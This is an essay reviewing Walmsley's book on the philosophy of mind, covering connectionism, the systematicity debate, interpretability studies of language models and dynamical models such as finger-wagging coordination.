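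Another problem was that the model coded each word as a set of triplets, each consisting of a sound and its neighbours. Pinker and Prince found that *algal* and *algalgal*, two words in the Australian language Oykangand, have the same code because they contain the same triplets. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, add some evidence that the scheme was also unnatural for networks. They trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, then tested several hypotheses about how the networks had recorded the order. Tagging letters with their neighbours always fitted worse than counting positions from both ends of the list.

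Most of these are faults of one model. Other networks can have hidden layers, a gradually growing vocabulary and information about meaning. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network that formed the past tense of new regular verbs almost perfectly. But when other researchers compared a similar network with people's judgements about invented verbs, the match was poor. So learning the past tense does not require a built-in rule, but it is still unclear whether people learn it the way these networks do.

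### Do networks have beliefs?

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that if connectionism is right, there are no beliefs. Everyday psychology, they said, treats beliefs as separate items. For example, we might say that Inga went to 53rd Street because of what she believed about the museum, and that her belief that Paris is in France played no part. But in many networks every weight contributes to everything the network has learned, so it makes no sense to ask which weights hold a particular fact.

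A network that Rumelhart built to represent rooms shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. As McClelland describes it, the units stood for features such as an oven or a bed, and the weights reflected how often these features occur together. No unit stood for a kitchen, yet if someone switched on the units for the oven and the sink, the network settled into a pattern that included the rest of a typical kitchen. A critic can say that the concept of a kitchen isn't stored anywhere, but a defender can reply that the concept is the pattern, which forms when it is needed and affects what happens next. Beliefs might be like that too, since everyday psychology has never included much about how the brain stores them.

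O'Madagain credits Walmsley with a middle course on representation, and the room network is a fair example of it. The network's representations are real but less explicit. It has internal states that stand for kitchens and bedrooms, but these would not appear in a list of its parts.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected to connectionism as a whole. Someone who can think "Mary loves John" can also think "John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn held that this property of thought, called systematicity, is no accident. A symbol system explains it because it builds both thoughts from the same three parts, and a system that can put them in one order can also put them in the other.

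A network need not contain those parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as four unrelated items and use them all correctly. But if every speaker knew all four, a list would not explain why nobody knew only three.

Connectionists therefore faced a dilemma. If a network has no parts that correspond to "John", "loves" and "Mary", it may happen to be systematic, but connectionism does not explain why minds always are. If it does have such parts, and processes that respond to their arrangement, it is a symbol system made of units and weights. Connectionism would then describe how the brain implements thought, as electronics describes how a computer runs a program, but it would not be a rival theory of thinking. Fodor and Pylyshyn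 did not object to connectionism in that role.

One reply is that symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Ken Aizawa's argument that a Turing machine could use the symbols "John", "loves" and "Mary" and be able to represent John's loving Mary but not the reverse. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that such a system is possible, but say that its designer would have to add a special restriction, whereas ordinary symbol systems are systematic by default. That is an advantage, but a smaller one than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, because evolution and learning don't always produce the system that is simplest to write down.

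Other critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Paul Smolensky gave the most constructive reply, showing how a network could represent structure using only numbers. Adding the numbers for "cats" and "dogs" loses the difference between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so Smolensky's method combines each word with its role before adding. Suppose "cats" is 1, "dogs" is 2, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 1). In a realistic version, the words and roles are long lists of numbers, and the sum mixes them so that no single number belongs to any one word.

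Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this mixing defeats Smolensky's proposal. The word "cats" is present in a written sentence, so it can affect what a machine does with the sentence. In Smolensky's sum, they argued, the parts exist only in the theorist's analysis and so cannot cause anything. Nobody at the time had a network trained on ordinary language to test this on.

### From AlexNet to language models

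In the autumn of 2012, weeks after Walmsley's book came out, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a network now known as AlexNet. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet learned by backpropagation, like the networks of the 1980s, but it had eight layers of adjustable weights and about 60 million parameters. Cameron Buckner's *Deep learning* (2019) argues that deep networks differ importantly in structure and mathematics from the shallower ones that philosophers had discussed, so some older conclusions about what networks can't do do not apply to them.

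Walmsley returned to the subject in "Artificial Intelligence, Recent Work", which University College Cork lists as a 2017 entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. His 2021 paper on transparency is about the machine-learning systems that came after the book. In its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he treats transparency as a question about knowledge as well as ethics. When nobody wrote a system's rules, its decisions may have no stated reasons that people can look up.

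The best-known attempt to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn with a modern network came from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in 2023. They used tiny invented languages in which a word like "fep" might mean a blue disc and "fep blicket" three blue discs. They trained a network on many of these languages, each presented as a few examples and a question. Then they gave it a new language and tested it on a new combination that included a word it had seen only on its own. It did about as well as the human participants, who got roughly 80 per cent right, while GPT-4 got 58 per cent.

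Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same network on 100 other questions of the same kind. It answered 51 perfectly, whatever the words and colours, but got 25 wrong every time. On one question its accuracy was 62 per cent when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. It had trained on rules that repeat a disc two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat one nine times. When they trained a new version without rules for four repetitions, it could not reliably learn those either. They didn't test people on these questions, but it is hard to imagine someone learning "three times" and "five times" and failing to learn "four times".

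That network was small and its training was narrow, so its failures are weak evidence about large language models. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report much better results for those. Even with GPT-2, from 2019, about two-thirds of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Later models could write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, which they are unlikely to have copied. Griffiths and colleagues still find a gap between networks and people. A misspelling or changed capitalization can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. But people's performance is uneven too, and they often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion.

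Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current general-purpose networks neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also denies that networks have human-like systematicity. The claim about behaviour is now difficult to defend, since the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture could hardly have done so if it lost track of a relation whenever the terms were swapped. The claim about explanation is stronger. As *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) emphasises, the 1988 challenge was about representations, and good answers alone don't show what produced them.

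### Looking inside

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, looked inside language models for the word-and-role structure Smolensky had proposed. They wrote a formula that combines words and roles in this way, and adjusted its numbers to match a model's internal states as closely as possible. Then they replaced those states with the formula's output. If the model still answered correctly, the formula had captured the information the model needed.

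They did this most thoroughly with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. With the best choice of roles, accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points on average. They could also edit one part of a representation without changing the rest. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. After they subtracted the numbers for "3" in its role and added those for "8", it answered −34, the correct result with 8 in place of 3. In another test they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model treated the economists as the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, about 90 per cent worked.

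These edits are good evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. If changing the part that stands for "3" changes the answer in the right way, that part helps produce the answer. Another test counts against the idea that the models keep a list of unrelated sentences. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without using examples of certain words in certain roles, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. The formula still predicted how models represented those combinations far better than it could have if the models stored each one separately.

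McCoy and colleagues chose tasks with an obvious structure and supplied the possible roles themselves, and they don't explain how the model produces its representations. Their evidence is therefore limited, but it suggests that a network can develop systematic representations that nobody designed.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this is the other half of their dilemma, since the network has turned out to implement a symbol system. That is partly right, and it concedes more than many connectionists of the 1980s wanted to. But the symbolic description is incomplete. In seven language models, McCoy and colleagues found that a separate decoder could often reconstruct a complicated sentence more accurately from their tidy formula than from the model's own state. They take this to mean that the model has the structure only approximately. Explaining the resulting errors, or how the structure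 arose from examples, also requires the theory of the network. Walmsley's middle course therefore looks sensible, because the representations are there even though no one can read them off the individual units.

The models don't explain why people are systematic. They learned from text written by people, so they may have picked up those people's systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals without language are systematic too, and those animals can't have learned to be systematic from text.

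## The dynamical approach, which the book defends

In chapter 6, Walmsley claims that the dynamical approach is an indispensable addition to other accounts of the mind. O'Madagain reports that Walmsley also makes a stronger claim, that cognitive processes are essentially temporal, so a theory that leaves out their timing leaves out part of what they are. The weaker claim could be true even if the stronger one is false.

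### Order and timing

Both claims rest on the philosopher Tim van Gelder's contrast between Turing machines and dynamical models, whose equations include elapsed time. A Turing machine's rules determine the order of its steps but not how long each one takes. The adding machine in chapter 1 gets five from three and two whether each step lasts a microsecond or a week. Walmsley groups connectionist networks with Turing machines because only the order of their steps matters.

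Van Gelder's favourite example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Eliasmith (1997) describes how it works in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted, hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the throttle, which slows the engine, so the arms drop and open the throttle again. A computer could do the same job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the throttle. The governor has no such steps, because the arms and the engine affect each other continuously. Van Gelder suggested that minds may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine.

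Eliasmith objects that Turing precisely defined a class of machines, whereas nobody has explained what a mind would need to have in common with a governor. He also complains that van Gelder counts neural networks as dynamical systems, although connectionists themselves say that networks compute. Walmsley's dividing line has a similar problem. The network that distinguishes mines from rocks has no timing, but the artificial insects in Walmsley's chapter are controlled by networks whose units change continuously.

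### Finger wagging

The best-known dynamical model in cognitive science describes people wagging their index fingers. In the in-phase pattern, both fingers point inwards, then both point outwards. In the anti-phase pattern, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. Both patterns are easy at low speed, but if people start in anti-phase and keep speeding up, their fingers tend to slip into the in-phase pattern.

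Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published an equation for this in 1985. It has one variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π, or half a cycle, for anti-phase movement. The equation gives the rate at which φ changes:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive numbers. *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (Zednik, 2011) explains that the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Both sines are zero when φ is 0 or π, so fingers exactly in either pattern would stay in it. Real fingers wobble, so they stay near a pattern only if small deviations from it shrink. Near φ = 0, a deviation d changes at the rate −(a + 4b)d, so it always shrinks. Near φ = π, the rate is (a − 4b)d, so the deviation shrinks only if b/a is more than 1/4.

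| With a = 1 | Rate of change near in-phase | Rate of change near anti-phase |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 (slow fingers) | −5d: wobbles die out | −3d: wobbles die out |
| b = 0.2 (fast fingers) | −1.8d: wobbles die out | +0.2d: wobbles grow |

When b is 1, both patterns are stable. Fingers that start more than about 104 degrees out of phase settle into anti-phase, and the rest settle into in-phase. When b is 0.2, the slightest wobble moves the fingers from anti-phase to in-phase, although nothing in the equation corresponds to an instruction to switch. The model predicts that they will stay in-phase if the person slows down again, because that pattern never became unstable.

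Walmsley's second example is Randall Beer's work on artificial insects. Beer simulated the insects' bodies and the small networks that controlled their legs. He used artificial evolution, rather than programming, to find connections that made the insects walk. O'Madagain describes how plotting the states of a sensory network and a motor network together over time shows which interactions between them help an insect learn to walk.

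### What such a model explains

In *Explanation in dynamical cognitive science* (2008), Walmsley argued that dynamical models give covering-law explanations, which deduce an event from general laws and particular conditions. Finger wagging fits this well. The equation is the law, and the conditions are that b/a has fallen to 0.2 and that the fingers started close to anti-phase. Together they imply that the fingers will move into phase. Walmsley added that many leading supporters of the approach say they want this kind of explanation.

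His other example was a model by Esther Thelen and her colleagues of a mistake that infants make. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant reaches for it there. Then the experimenter hides it at place B in full view. Infants of seven to twelve months often still reach for A. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought they did not yet know that objects exist independently of what one does with them. But as van Eck (2018) points out in *Rethinking the explanatory power of dynamical models in cognitive science*, Piaget's account doesn't explain why small changes can prevent the mistake. Infants make it less often if an adult holds them standing up, for instance, or if they can reach with little or no delay.

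In Thelen's model, the memory of earlier reaches pulls the infant towards A, while the sight of the toy being hidden pulls towards B. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why delay matters. Suppose the memory adds a steady 2 to A, and the sight of the toy adds 5 to B, an amount that halves every second. After one second B is ahead by 2.5 to 2, and after two seconds A is ahead by 2 to 1.25, although the infant's knowledge of objects is the same in both cases.

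One difficulty for Walmsley's account is that a deduction may not explain anything. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Another difficulty is that φ and b/a are features of the movement itself, so the equation might only describe what fingers do. Walmsley and others answer that the equation also covers cases nobody has observed, such as what would happen if someone knocked one finger out of rhythm. Zednik thinks this doesn't answer the objection, since the equation still doesn't explain why it holds or when it would fail.

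In *The Covering Law Model Applied to Dynamical Cognitive Science*, Gervais and Weber (2011) agree with Walmsley that dynamical models provide explanations. But they think his account makes the models look weaker than they are, because it leaves out causes and requires exceptionless laws, which the models don't have.

A recent experiment supports the point about exceptions. Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, had people wag their fingers to a metronome that sped up from one beat a second to three. Of the eight people whose results they analysed, five switched from anti-phase to in-phase when told to let any change happen, at between 1.5 and 2.25 beats a second. When told to resist the change, three of those five avoided it and the other two delayed it, though their fingers wobbled more. Practice may account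 for part of the difference, because everyone did the trials without resisting first. They were done in that order because people in a pilot study who began by resisting found it very hard to stop. Dechaux and colleagues responded by adding the effect of intention to the equation. That is a reasonable way to improve a law, but it means the original applies only to people who aren't trying to resist.

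Zednik accepts Walmsley's account of finger wagging but not his account of the infants' reaching. He thinks Thelen's model describes a mechanism, a set of parts or processes whose organised activity produces the behaviour. The model combines three separate inputs: the layout of the task, the sight of the toy being hidden and the memory of earlier reaches. Walmsley had pointed out that the model is a single equation from which one can deduce predictions. Zednik replies that an equation can describe a mechanism just as well as it can describe a law.

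Van Eck argues instead that the model explains the mistake by identifying a cause, the memory of earlier reaches, and the circumstances in which that cause makes a difference. Evidence of an underlying mechanism would make the explanation more credible, but the explanation does not have to describe the mechanism. This view seems to fit the infant case best, since the most striking results there are about circumstances. It also suggests that dynamical models do not all explain in the same way. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer now holds that dynamical approaches are too varied to come under one "dynamical hypothesis", and that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak on its own to be a theory of anything.

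### From walking to thinking

O'Madagain remarks that centipedes walk very well but hardly anyone supposes they think, which raises the question of why models of walking and finger wagging should tell us about the mind. Walmsley answers with incrementalism, the strategy of explaining simple skills first and building up to thought. Its slogan, "today the earwig, tomorrow, man", comes from the title of a 1991 paper by David Kirsh, who put a question mark at the end and was sceptical. O'Madagain reports three reasons Walmsley gives for incrementalism.

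The first argument comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that react well to a changing environment than it then took to produce speech and chess. So reacting in real time is probably the harder problem, and anything that solves it might quickly develop speech and chess.

AI acquired these abilities in a different order. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, when no robot could have cleared the table in an unfamiliar kitchen. Language models passed Turing's test in 2025, when household robots had improved quickly but were still unreliable at jobs like loading a dishwasher. Brooks was right that real-time skills are harder to build than a chess player, but his argument also encouraged the mistaken idea that AI would have to master those skills first.

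A defender of incrementalism can answer that language models learned from text written by people, who did have bodies and real-time skills, so the models' success is weak evidence about how language arose. That is a fair defence of incrementalism as an account of human minds. To test Brooks's prediction properly, someone would have to build a robot that could cope with the world as well as an ape does, without training it on human text, and see whether it then learned to talk easily.

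Walmsley's second reason builds on the first. If coping with a changing environment is the harder task, perhaps it is the real achievement of cognition, and chess is peripheral. But difficulty is a poor guide to what counts as cognition. The immune system also took a very long time to evolve and is very hard to copy, and nobody thinks it belongs in a theory of thought for that reason. A better argument is that finding one's way around involves memory, attention and anticipation, which any theory of the mind has to explain.

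The third reason is that dynamical models already cover more than movement. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, for example, modelled a decision as a set of preferences that rise and fall until one passes a threshold, so their theory can predict how long a choice takes as well as what a person chooses. Eliasmith points out that the two call their model computational, so its success doesn't count against computation.

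Beer's work on perceptual categorisation is a clearer example. As Zednik describes it, a simulated agent with a network of 14 units moves left and right beneath a falling object, and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Artificial evolution produced an agent that moves from side to side under the object before settling on a response, which Beer had not designed it to do. Whether it turns back at a given point depends on where it is and how long it has been there, so the timing of its movements is part of how it tells the shapes apart. This is the most persuasive of the three reasons because it is a result rather than a forecast, though telling circles from diamonds is still far from doing arithmetic.

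### Could a thought take no time?

O'Madagain uses arithmetic as an example against the stronger claim, that cognitive processes are essentially temporal. The thought that 1 + 1 = 2 is not about anything that changes, so having it need not involve keeping up with anything. He thinks a being could perhaps have this thought in an instant, or even without existing in time. He also mentions the disputed idea that plants think, but much more slowly than people. He suspects that Walmsley's position rules out such cases, which would make it a form of "time-chauvinism", the counterpart of meat-chauvinism.

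Walmsley allows that thinking could occur in different materials. In a passage that O'Madagain quotes from page 150, Walmsley supposes that the equations for thinking and for the brain turn out to have the same form. We could then say that thinking had been functionally reduced to the workings of the brain. But another system, perhaps a nonliving one, could also think if its parts were arranged to fill "the requisite functional role". *Coordination Dynamics* (2020) recounts that researchers have already tried the finger-wagging equations on a different system, two hands belonging to different people.

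Walmsley had discussed this kind of reduction in *Emergence and reduction in dynamical cognitive science* (2010). Many people felt that the dynamical approach fits naturally with emergentism, the view that the mind is something over and above its physical basis. Walmsley saw a conflict, because standard versions of emergentism hold that nobody could deduce the mental facts from the physical ones, whereas a covering-law explanation is a deduction. He suggested that supporters could either redefine emergence as a relationship between laws or accept functional reduction, and he left the choice open.

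The passage on page 150 can also deal with the slow plants. In the finger-wagging equation, a and b are rates. If everything in a creature's body ran ten times slower than in a human's, both would be a tenth as large, so if the human's were 1 and 0.2, the creature's would be 0.1 and 0.02. The ratio b/a would still be 0.2, so anti-phase would be unstable for the creature too, and its fingers would make the same switch in ten times as long. Cass and Hogan (2021), in *Two dimensionless parameters and a mechanical analogue for the HKB model*, found something similar in a fuller version that treats each finger as an oscillator. If the damping and the coupling between the fingers are weak, the behaviour depends on just two ratios after time and amplitude are rescaled. So a dynamical model of thought would not have to specify how many seconds a thought takes.

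Rescaling does not help with a thought that takes no time, because without duration there are no rates to compare. But such a thought is a problem for the functionalist too, because it's hard to see what a mental state could do in a being outside time. A thought at a single instant is less of a problem for either side. A car can be travelling at 50 kilometres an hour at exactly noon, but only because of where it is just before and just after. A dynamicist can likewise say that someone believes at noon that 1 + 1 = 2 only because of the states they are in just before and just after.

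O'Madagain has a more ordinary complaint that is harder to answer, which is that the passage rules out the same thought occurring both in a system where timing matters and in one where only the order of steps matters. In 2014 this was a question about imaginary cases, but language models are now a real case.

### Machines without a clock

A language model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. For each one, it passes the text so far through a fixed series of layers and adds the result to the text before starting again. Pausing the computer for a week between two words would not change the next word, provided the program used the same random numbers, if any. Models often do better if they write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is because they perform more steps, not because more time passes.

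These systems can hold a conversation well enough to pass for human, and one of them disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. If either achievement counts as cognition, then cognition is not essentially temporal in Walmsley's sense. A defender could deny that they count, but would need a reason other than the missing timing, since whether timing is essential is the point in dispute. Van Gelder avoided the problem by limiting his hypothesis to people and other animals and taking no position on whether digital computers could think. Walmsley can't do the same as easily, because his book asks whether a machine could think.

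A computer is itself a dynamical system, with voltages that change continuously, but pointing this out is not an adequate reply, because engineers design chips so that small differences in voltage and timing don't affect the result. *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a page on the statistician Cosma Shalizi's website last updated in January 2026, goes further and calls the opposition between dynamics and computation misguided. If we group the continuous states of a physical system into a few classes, the changes from one class to another can follow the rules of a symbolic program. Whether the brain works like this is a hard empirical question, and the continuity of its activity doesn't settle it.

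The weaker claim, that dynamics is an indispensable supplement, is much easier to defend. Unlike a proof, which is just as good a week late, an attempt to catch a ball fails if it comes too late. This is also true when a language model controls a robot, since nobody could predict whether the robot will catch the ball without knowing how the model's delays compare with the ball's speed. Even spoken conversation depends on timing. The typical gap between speakers is about a fifth of a second, which is less time than it takes to plan a sentence, so people must start preparing their answers while the other person is still talking.
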